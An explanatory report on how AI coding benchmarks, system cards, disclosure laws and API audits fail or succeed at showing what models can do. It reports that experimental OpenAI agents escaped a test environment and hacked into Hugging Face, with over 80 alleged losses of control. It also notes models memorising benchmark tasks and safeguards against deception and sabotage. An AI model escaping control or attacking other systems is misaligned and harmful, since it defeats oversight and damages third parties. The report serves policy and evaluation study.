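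OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test three models from different companies for memorized details of every task. GPT-5 had the issue, the human fix and the tests, and up to 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized. Given only a task's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the issue and the fix, including line numbers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and GPT-5.2 produced the fix from a short hint. Because GPT-5 had the answers, its prompts could have given too much away, so OpenAI used another model to check them, and people reviewed the published examples.

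This is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks in training. It does not show how much that raised their scores, and OpenAI gave no estimate. Researchers can get closer to an estimate by comparing a model's results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, who sorted the questions in two older coding benchmarks by their similarity to training data. They found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the most and least similar questions. Another coding benchmark, LiveCodeBench, dates its problems so that testers can use only those published after a model's training data ends.

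### Would the project's programmers accept the patch?

Even a sound test may pass a patch that a project's maintainers would not want. Maintainers are the programmers who run an open-source project and decide which patches to merge into its code. In a study published in March 2026, four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 patches by five models. The researchers did not tell them whether a person or an AI system had written each patch.

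Maintainers don't always agree, so the researchers also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. To allow for this, the researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still about 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores on average, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. Some had poor style, some broke other code, and some did not properly fix the problem.

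The result is a strong reason not to expect a model that scores 80% to fix 80% of the bugs on a company's list. It doesn't establish a limit on what AI can do, because the models had only one attempt at each task, whereas a human contributor would usually get comments and try again. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The same maintainers reviewed 31 patches from 27 tasks that had failed the tests, and found only one task where the tests had rejected an acceptable patch. This seems hard to reconcile with the 82 flawed tasks OpenAI found. Part of the explanation may be that a patch that fails an unfair test can also be a bad patch. The sample was also small, and OpenAI had deliberately looked where unfair tests were most likely.

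### SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierCode

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of these tasks, in which software flagged 286 as suspicious and five engineers reviewed each of those. The engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the public tasks, while AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation in July.

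For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' main complaint was that the tests were too lenient. For about another 25%, the tests or instructions made it hard for a correct patch to pass. If no correct patch could pass on those tasks, a model using only the information it was given could not score above about 75%, yet the best model reached 80.3%. Either some models guessed or remembered requirements they hadn't been given, or some of the tasks were less broken than the engineers thought. Developers themselves suspect memorisation. Ganhotra notes that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it added a footnote about evidence of memorisation to the model's SWE-Bench Pro score.

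The original benchmark's creators have moved on to other kinds of test. SWE-bench's website lists ProgramBench, released in May 2026, in which models write whole programs from scratch.

FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, is designed to measure whether a maintainer would merge a patch. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 maintainers wrote the 150 tasks in the first version, spending over 40 hours on each. Tests check whether the code works, and a language model judges qualities such as readability. Each task has some blocking criteria, which a patch must meet for a maintainer to accept it, and a patch that fails any of them scores zero. To find weak criteria, the task's author checks whether a deliberately bad patch can pass, then whether an unusual but correct one fails.

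Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on October 27, describes a harder version with larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version.

FrontierCode deliberately grades models on requirements that the instructions leave out, which OpenAI had counted as a fault in SWE-bench Verified. Cognition argues that a good programmer could infer these requirements from the instructions and the existing code. In one task, a model had to write a new function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines the old way. The output was identical, but a later change to the function would have affected only the first line, so the patch failed. Failing it seems fair, though other cases must be closer,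 and requiring a function name that nobody could guess is clearly unfair.

Outsiders can't judge those closer cases, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) uses the term "private evaluators" for organisations that hide some or all of their testing process. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified only because its tasks were public, which also let models memorise them. Cognition lets any developer submit a model for testing, but it also sells its own coding agent, Devin, and buyers have to trust that it grades fairly. It could reduce the need for trust by giving an independent auditor access to the tasks, or by publishing tasks when it retires them.

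### Does a benchmark measure the ability it names?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how the makers of language-model benchmarks address construct validity. They searched the proceedings of six leading conferences, narrowed 46,114 papers to 445 that introduced a benchmark, and had 29 experts review them using the same set of questions. Agreement between reviewers who rated the same paper was only moderate, so the review's percentages are approximate.

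About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% gave any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. SWE-bench was unusually good on this last measure because its issues came from real projects. But a buyer who relies on its score has to assume that passing the tests means fixing the issue, that the model worked out the fix instead of remembering it, and that success on these issues predicts success elsewhere. The audits and the maintainers' reviews cast doubt on the first two assumptions. On the third, the research group Epoch AI observed that the benchmark mainly covers simple bugs in a few well-known Python projects.

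In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ranked 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings, a statistical check that does not require inspecting the tasks. Two tests of reasoning should rank models similarly, and they should agree with each other more than either agrees with a test of knowledge. Among the benchmarks of ability, however, rankings often agreed as closely across different abilities as within one. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like other tests of bias. The study covered only tasks that a model answers in one turn, which excluded SWE-bench, but its results give reason to doubt that a high score reflects the specific skill a benchmark is named for.

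### Error bars on a score of 80%

The 500 tasks are a sample of all the issues a model might face, and a different sample would have produced a somewhat different score. If the tasks are independent, the standard error of a score p on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 80% on 500 tasks:

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points.

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 76.5% to 83.5%. A company that tested a model on 100 of its own old bugs would get a standard error of 4 points at the same score.

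Comparing two models on the same tasks is more precise, because only the tasks where their results differ affect the comparison. Suppose model A solves 24 tasks that model B fails, and B solves 16 that A fails. A leads by 8 of the 500 tasks, or 1.6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.3 points (√40 ÷ 500). A lead that small could easily be luck, though it might separate first place from third on a leaderboard.

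The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are not independent, because they come from only 12 projects and 231 of them come from Django. A model that knows Django well will tend to do well on all 231. Let ρ be the correlation between a model's results on two tasks from the same project. Clustering then multiplies the square of the standard error by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the sum of the squared project sizes divided by 500. For this benchmark k is about 129, which is high because Django is so large. The effect is considerable even for small correlations, such as these illustrative ones:

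| ρ | Standard error | 95% interval for a score of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 points | 76.5% to 83.5% |
| 0.01 | 2.7 points | 74.7% to 85.3% |
| 0.05 | 4.9 points | 70.5% to 89.5% |

The wider intervals apply to a company that wants to know how well a model will work on its own software. Someone interested only in these 12 projects can ignore much of the extra uncertainty. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of benchmark papers used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

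Error bars also leave out differences in how people run the test. A model works through a scaffold, which is the software that lets it search files, edit code and run commands. In 2024, OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on a smaller version of SWE-bench varied from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold. The number of tasks can also vary. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* says the group uses only the 484 tasks it has validated on its own computers. The default results on SWE-bench's website now come from running every model in the same scaffold, which makes the comparison fairer but may not reflect what a customer's own product can do.

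### Publishing the best of many scores

A developer that takes a test many times and publishes only its best result can gain points from luck alone. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings with a formula similar to those used in chess. A model rated 17 points above another should win about 52% of their contests.

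The researchers analyzed data from two million contests and found that a few companies could test several versions of a model privately and choose which one to publish. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the month before it released Llama 4. To measure the advantage, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model without telling the site. One copy was rated 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

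Each of these ratings had a 95% interval of about 21 points either way, so its standard error was about 11. With errors of that size, the higher-scoring of two identical copies would on average score 6 points above the model's true rating. The highest-scoring of ten would score about 17 points above it, and the highest-scoring of 27 about 22. Real versions differ in quality, so choosing the top scorer also favors better models. A site could separate luck from quality by collecting new votes for the chosen version and ignoring the old ones.

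Singh and colleagues also trained models on varying amounts of data from the site. Raising that data's share of the training set from 0% to 70% increased the win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the site. Their experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on anyone's honesty about other companies, and Cohere's rivals could repeat it.

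Developers can also try several scaffolds on a coding benchmark and choose which benchmarks to announce. Ganhotra wants every score to come with an audit trail covering how people reviewed the benchmark, what unstated requirements its tests enforce, what the makers did about leaks, and how uncertain the score is. It would also include a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks.

### Would official standards have caught the faults?

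Standards could make this kind of disclosure routine, but many cover a company's procedures rather than its AI systems' performance. NIST, the US government's standards institute, comes closest to addressing the problem with its guidance on automated benchmark evaluations of language models, which it published as a draft in January 2026. The guidance covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. It is voluntary and certifies neither a company's procedures nor a model's score.

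ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. Certification under this standard covers how a company manages AI, such as who is responsible for risks and how staff review them, rather than a measured property of its AI systems. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained this certification. Another ISO/IEC document, TS 4213 from 2022, describes how to measure and report the performance of programs that sort things into categories, but it doesn't set a minimum score.

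In 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards to support the EU's AI Act. Once the Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. A draft on quality management, prEN 18286, which went out for public comment in October 2025, covers procedures. Planned standards on accuracy and robustness are closer to measured properties. The work ran so late that in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules that the standards support. Those rules cover high-risk uses such as hiring and usually wouldn't apply to an ordinary coding assistant.

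An auditor checking a company's management system would have had no reason to read the pylint tests and notice the missing function name. A standard for measuring accuracy wouldn't have helped either, because accuracy is measured against an answer key, and here the key was wrong. Someone following NIST's guidance would have had better reason to look for contamination and report error bars. But OpenAI's 2024 screening was already more careful than most. It used three reviewers for each task, and OpenAI published their ratings and warned about contamination, yet at least 82 flawed tasks still got through.

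Engineers found the broken tasks by studying what a much stronger model kept failing. This would have been far harder in 2024, because GPT-4o failed about two-thirds of the benchmark, and many of those failures were due to its limited ability rather than flaws in the tasks. The most useful standard would therefore have required repeated audits as scores rose, covering both the tasks that the best models keep failing and a sample of those they pass, and would have made somebody responsible for the audits. Such audits are starting to take less human work. AI agents did much of the checking in OpenAI's review of SWE-Bench Pro, although human engineers still found 49 more broken tasks than the agents did.

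## System cards for frontier models and California's disclosure law

Buyers learned about the faults in SWE-bench Verified because OpenAI chose to audit the benchmark and publish the result. AI companies also used to decide what to tell the public about a new model, usually in a system card released with it. Since January 2026, a California law has required developers of the most powerful models to publish some of this information, and they can face penalties for misleading the public about catastrophic risks.

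### From model cards to system cards

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card in 2019. It would be a one- or two-page document for people deciding whether to use a model, with separate test results for different groups of people. One example card covered a program that detects smiles in photographs. Among people the program labelled as smiling, it was wrong much more often about older men than about other groups, so anyone planning to use it on photographs of older men could take that into account.

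A chatbot is harder to describe than the model inside it, because its developer adds filters, standing instructions and tools that change how it behaves. Companies therefore began to publish system cards, which cover the whole product. OpenAI's 2023 card for GPT-4 was 60 pages long, and Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 was 120.

The subject matter of these documents changed too. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared the documents for five leading models. OpenAI's document for GPT-5 described the most extensive safety tests, including attacks by outside teams and assessments of biological risk. Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 covered cheating on tests and the model's welfare. Much of this helps readers judge whether the company should have released the model. A law firm that wants to know how often the model misreads a contract will probably not find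 the answer in these documents and will have to run its own test.

### What an outsider can do with one card

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, from February 2026, describes a model that writes software and can work on long tasks. Its contents differ greatly in how far an outsider can check them:

| What OpenAI reports | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|
| Users can choose which websites the agent may visit in each project | Test this with an ordinary account |
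| A score on CVE-Bench, a public set of known security flaws in web applications | Run the same benchmark, with some difficulty |
| A score for avoiding destructive actions, such as deleting a user's files | Compare it with OpenAI's scores for its earlier coding models |
| "High" capability in biology and cybersecurity | Compare it with OpenAI's other models, but not directly with models from companies that define their levels differently |
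| Capability in AI self-improvement below "High" | Mostly take OpenAI's word |

Even the public benchmark is hard for outsiders to repeat, because OpenAI's safeguards can block suspicious cybersecurity requests or divert them to a weaker model. An outsider might therefore get a lower score even if OpenAI's figure is right. Companies sometimes give outside evaluators better access, but readers then have to trust the evaluators as well.

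Some statements are easier to believe because they go against the company's interests. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached its High threshold in cybersecurity, but it applied the High classification anyway, which triggered extra safeguards under its own rules. Warnings can be useful even if no one has verified them. In the card, OpenAI warns that an agent with internet access may leak passwords or follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page, and it advises users to allow only trusted sites.

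### Late and missing cards

Some developers have released models before publishing a card, or without publishing one at all. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published the model's first card, a six-page document, about three weeks later. Google said that the release was experimental and that documentation would follow when the model became generally available. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and said it would not publish a separate system card because the model was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a card about six weeks later.

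Both explanations relied on labels the companies chose themselves. People were already using Gemini 2.5 Pro for real work, so its errors mattered as much to them whether or not Google called it experimental. A card published three weeks late also can't help customers who had to decide on the first day whether to use the model.

### How researchers score the documents

In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues published an analysis of 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They checked which sections of a standard template each card included. Most cards described training, but fewer than one in five had anything under limitations or evaluation. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and downloads of those models rose moderately afterwards.

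Mamirov and colleagues examined the documents for the five leading models and 100 cards from Hugging Face. They found 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use a model and eight for licences. This variation makes it hard to write software that compares models' limits, and a person has to search through each document.

They then scored the public documentation of 50 models. A program searched the web for information on each topic, and three language models independently labelled the topic as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. The majority label was used. The whole process cost less than $3. They weighted the labels to give each model a score out of 100, with 45 points for safety tests and critical risks. The largest gap was in information about deception by the model, where the 50 models together lost 148 of a possible 200 points.

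The weights are debatable, because naming a model's developer earns one point, the same as publishing the results of red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose a model's size or the sources of its training data. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton compile the index and invite companies to submit reports. In December 2025 they scored 13 companies. Six had not submitted a report, so the researchers gathered the information themselves and used an AI agent to look for anything they had missed.

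The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024 but above the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Six companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about the model itself. The researchers had replaced some indicators and made others stricter, so the 17-point fall does not mean that the same companies disclosed that much less. Only 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

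In the two December 2025 studies, xAI came joint last in the Index but was among the leaders in Mamirov and colleagues' ranking, at about 80%. The results differ because the Index includes a company's data, practices and effects on the world, while Mamirov and colleagues gave most weight to topics that a safety report would cover. Whether xAI counts as transparent therefore depends on what a customer wants it to disclose.

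None of these scores measures accuracy. A company would earn the same points for an invented test result as for an honest one. Epic's information sheet for its first sepsis alarm would have earned credit for stating an accuracy that the alarm later fell short of in Michigan. A high score therefore does not establish that a company's model is reliable, though a low score can be a good reason to ask the company for more information.

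### What California requires at release

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and then asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), set out a "trust but verify" approach. In September 2025, Newsom signed the resulting law, SB 53, which is less strict than SB 1047 and took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

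When a covered developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report. WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025) lists the contents:

- the release date, and the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its intended uses and any restrictions on its deployment
- for large developers, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of any outside evaluators.

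The developer can include all this in a system card or model card, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) notes. Large developers must also publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It largely doesn't cover ordinary reliability, so a developer doesn't have to publish how often its model gives wrong medical advice or writes faulty code.

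The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own frameworks. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. According to McGuireWoods (2025), only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum penalty is 0.2% of that revenue, so a single penalty would matter mainly for the publicity.

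The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. Companies have to explain whether and how they manage the risks, but they choose the methods. An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give auditing firms time to grow. Legislators dropped that requirement, which removed most of the routine checking of whether published reports are true.

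### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Within six weeks of the law taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken it (Fortune, 2026). The group argued that OpenAI had classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity risk but appeared to have released it without the special safeguards that OpenAI's framework requires for such models. Those safeguards are meant to prevent models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research.

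OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said a model needs the extra safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy, meaning that it can work independently for long periods. OpenAI did not believe that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, yet it promotes the model in the system card as able to take on "long-running tasks". Both may be true if OpenAI defines autonomy strictly, but outsiders can't tell without a precise definition and a test.

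Requiring both a framework and a system card lets outsiders check one against the other. The Midas Project made its case this way and needed no inside information. But the company writes both documents, and vague wording in the framework makes a breach harder to prove. The attorney general does not appear to have brought a case over the card.

### Documents for regulators in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act relies less on public documents. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation for regulators, including details of the model's design, training and energy use. They must also explain the model's capabilities and limitations to companies that build products on it. The main public document is a summary of the training data.

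A code of practice from July 2025 sets out how to meet these duties and includes a standard form for the documentation. Developers of the most powerful models also agree to send the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. They publish summaries only where that would help manage the risks. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act's duties still apply to both companies.

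Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules or give it misleading information. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can demand details that no company would publish, but a hospital or law firm sees little of what the Commission receives and has to trust it to read the documents and act on them.

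### An incident that California's law did not cover

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at that office, told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", as Mission Local reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the law's definition, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The public learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators.

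A system card could not have warned Hugging Face either, because developers publish cards for models they release, and these models were still experimental. SB 53 does cover risks from a company's internal use of its models, but large developers send their assessments of those risks to the state in summary, and the bill text reproduced by Sidley provides a confidential channel for these summaries.

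*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, reviewed the law about a year after it passed. It describes the law as a critical first step whose main purpose is to produce evidence for later policies. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and government bodies are supposed to verify it, but verification remains underdeveloped. The report urges California to build its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Basic questions also remain open, including how detailed the safety frameworks should be. The report discloses that three contributors have since taken jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services.

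Other reviewers disagree about whether disclosure is enough. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the law with ten principles, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Legislators in New York and Illinois seem to agree, since they have passed similar laws. The Hugging Face case supports a narrower criticism, that a reporting law should cover an AI system that escapes and attacks another company.

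### Lawsuits over safety statements

State attorneys general have meanwhile turned to older laws against deceiving consumers. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits are separate but coordinated, and that large passages are identical.

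Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states allege OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failed to disclose known risks, including that the chatbot can reinforce delusions and give dangerous medical advice. They want penalties, damages and court orders to change the product. Some also want to restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving models unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values. OpenAI pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. According to Digital Policy Alert, Florida had filed a similar suit in June and asked for a temporary injunction in September.

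California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint's front page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

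No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true. If the cases go ahead, the states can demand internal emails and test records and question employees under oath. They could then compare what OpenAI told the public with what its staff knew, which readers of a system card cannot do. This check is slow and expensive, and it usually comes after the harm. Companies can also resist it. California served a subpoena on OpenAI in September, and its complaint alleges that the company has answered its subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

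### The case against fuller disclosure

Companies have some good reasons to hold information back. A detailed account of how a model broke into a computer network could help criminals do the same, and a full description of its safeguards could help people get around them. Both risks are stronger reasons to withhold working instructions than to withhold results. OpenAI, for example, can publish how many simulated attacks succeeded without explaining how to carry them out.

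Trade secrets are a second reason. In December 2025, xAI sued to block a different California law, which requires developers to describe their training data. xAI argued that such data are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). This argument has some force for a list of data sources, which a rival could copy, but much less for error rates, which would mostly help customers.

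SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish. They must say what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. This is a reasonable compromise if somebody eventually reads the full version. The EU goes further by letting regulators request confidential documents directly.

Disclosure can also become box-ticking. Mamirov and colleagues note that good documentation takes dedicated staff, and that companies face several overlapping templates. They propose a common core of 20 to 30 machine-readable items, which would make it easier to compare models and notice when a developer has dropped an item. But a fixed list could make box-ticking worse, because a company can fill in every field with vague or favourable statements. A requirement to publish the test itself, or to let an outsider repeat it, would be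 harder to satisfy with such statements.

Companies that face lawsuits over their safety statements may decide to make fewer of them. Consumer protection law by itself encourages this, since a company that promises nothing specific is harder to accuse of breaking a promise. SB 53 limits this effect for large developers by requiring them to publish a framework and a risk summary, but it sets no standard of detail that would prevent them from making both less specific.

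## Checking that the model being served is the model that was tested

A benchmark score or a system card describes one set of weights (the numbers a model learned in training) running with particular software and settings. Most customers never receive the weights. They send a prompt to a company's server through an interface called an API and get text back. The company may have compressed the model to save money, updated it or set it up wrongly since it was tested, and customers can seldom tell from the text alone.

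### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the complaints to three faults in the servers, not in the models.

The first began on August 5, when Anthropic's system started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for an upcoming version that would accept much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until August 29, when a routine change to how the company distributed traffic made the problem worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, the system misdirected 16% of requests. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had a much larger share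 of their requests misdirected than average.

On August 25, Anthropic introduced a configuration error on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (words or pieces of words) that made no sense in context, and some people who asked questions in English got answers with Thai or Chinese characters in them. The error affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

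The third fault came from new code for choosing tokens, which Anthropic deployed at about the same time. The code triggered a hidden bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips, so the search for the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and withdrew the code from that model on September 4, then from Opus 3 on September 12 after users reported similar problems.

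Anthropic used benchmarks and tried changes on small groups first, but these checks missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The compiler bug also came and went depending on unrelated factors, such as whether debugging tools were switched on. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The company eventually investigated because complaints kept coming. It now plans to run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use.

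Customers who bought Claude through other companies had fewer problems. Misdirected requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic also wrote that it never lowers a model's quality because of demand or server load. Nobody outside the company can check that statement, although the rest of the account is fairly credible because it embarrasses the company.

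### How Kimi K2 varied between hosts

Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 model, so other companies can host it and sell access. Kimi K2 is designed for agents, which act through tool calls. These are short structured messages that request an action from other software, such as running a search. After complaints about the accuracy of these calls, Moonshot began testing the hosts. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host the same 4,000 requests and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own service. It measures how closely the host agrees with Moonshot's service on when to make a tool call, and what share of the host's calls have a valid format.

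These are some of the results for one version of the model on November 15, 2025:

| Service | Tool calls made | Valid calls | Share valid | Similarity to Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 1,274 | 100% | – |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 1,453 | 100% | 80% or more |
| Chutes | 1,271 | 1,229 | 97% | 80% or more |
| Together | 1,266 | 911 | 72% | 80% or more |
| Groq | 1,042 | 1,042 | 100% | 70% |
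| Nebius | 644 | 544 | 84% | 51% |

Of the 12 outside companies tested on this version, five made no invalid calls, while four made invalid calls more than a quarter of the time. An agent that needs ten valid calls in a row and gets each one right 72% of the time would finish about 4% of its tasks, if the errors are independent and it cannot retry. Moonshot set the pass mark for similarity at 80% because its own service, tested repeatedly, scored 84% on average. The model chooses tokens partly at random, so even an identical copy would not score 100%.

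A host can get a low score even when it is serving the genuine model. An engineer testing vLLM, a free program for running models, loaded the genuine Kimi weights and got only 218 valid calls, while Moonshot's service made more than 1,200. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* explains that the program was leaving out the marker that starts the model's reply, so the model often continued the user's text instead. The program also turned empty messages into stray characters in the prompt.

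After Moonshot and the engineer fixed these faults, valid calls rose to 1,007. Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's service has a component called the Enforcer that prevents such calls, so its perfect score is partly due to software that other hosts don't get with the weights. The four hosts with the most invalid calls scored close to vLLM's 76%, possibly because they lacked a similar component.

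Moonshot competes with the companies it tests, but it has published the scoring program and half of the test requests, so a host that disputes its result can repeat much of the test. A later version has six checks, including long mathematics problems that expose faults short tests miss. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that the full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. Running it is cheap for a hosting company but not for most of its customers.

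### Comparing samples of text

Customers can run a cheaper test without the host's cooperation if somebody has a trustworthy copy of the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used a two-sample test, which estimates whether two sets of data come from the same source:

1. Choose some prompts, such as 25 unfinished paragraphs from Wikipedia.
2. Collect about ten continuations of each from the API and ten from the reference weights, with the same settings.
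3. Take pairs of continuations of the same prompt and count the positions where both have the same token.
4. Calculate the distance between the two sets: the average number of matches within the reference set, plus the average within the API's set, minus twice the average between the sets.
5. Shuffle the continuations between the two sets at random and recalculate the distance, many times over. If the real distance is larger than 99% of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

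Suppose two continuations from the same set match in 12 of 50 positions on average. If the API runs the reference model, continuations from different sets should also match in about 12, and the distance should be about 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If they match in only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6.

The researchers first tried the test on models they had altered themselves, for example by quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to make a model cheaper to run. With ten samples per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. In the summer of 2024 they applied it to 31 commercial endpoints, through which nine companies served four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven endpoints failed, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's four. Each audit cost less than $1. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The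 paper discloses this connection and states that no company saw the results before publication.

A failed test shows that the output differs from the reference, but not why it differs or whether it is worse. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. But its answers seemed less varied than the original's, which a change of settings could explain. The size of the difference from the reference correlated only moderately with the difference in accuracy on a coding test.

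The test is also weak against a host that is trying to cheat. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, simulated a host that sends a random 20% of requests to a quantized version and the rest to the real model. The test flagged this host no more often than it would flag an honest one. A host could also recognise well-known test prompts and use the real model only for those. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much, because a hidden instruction from the host can make it give another model's name.

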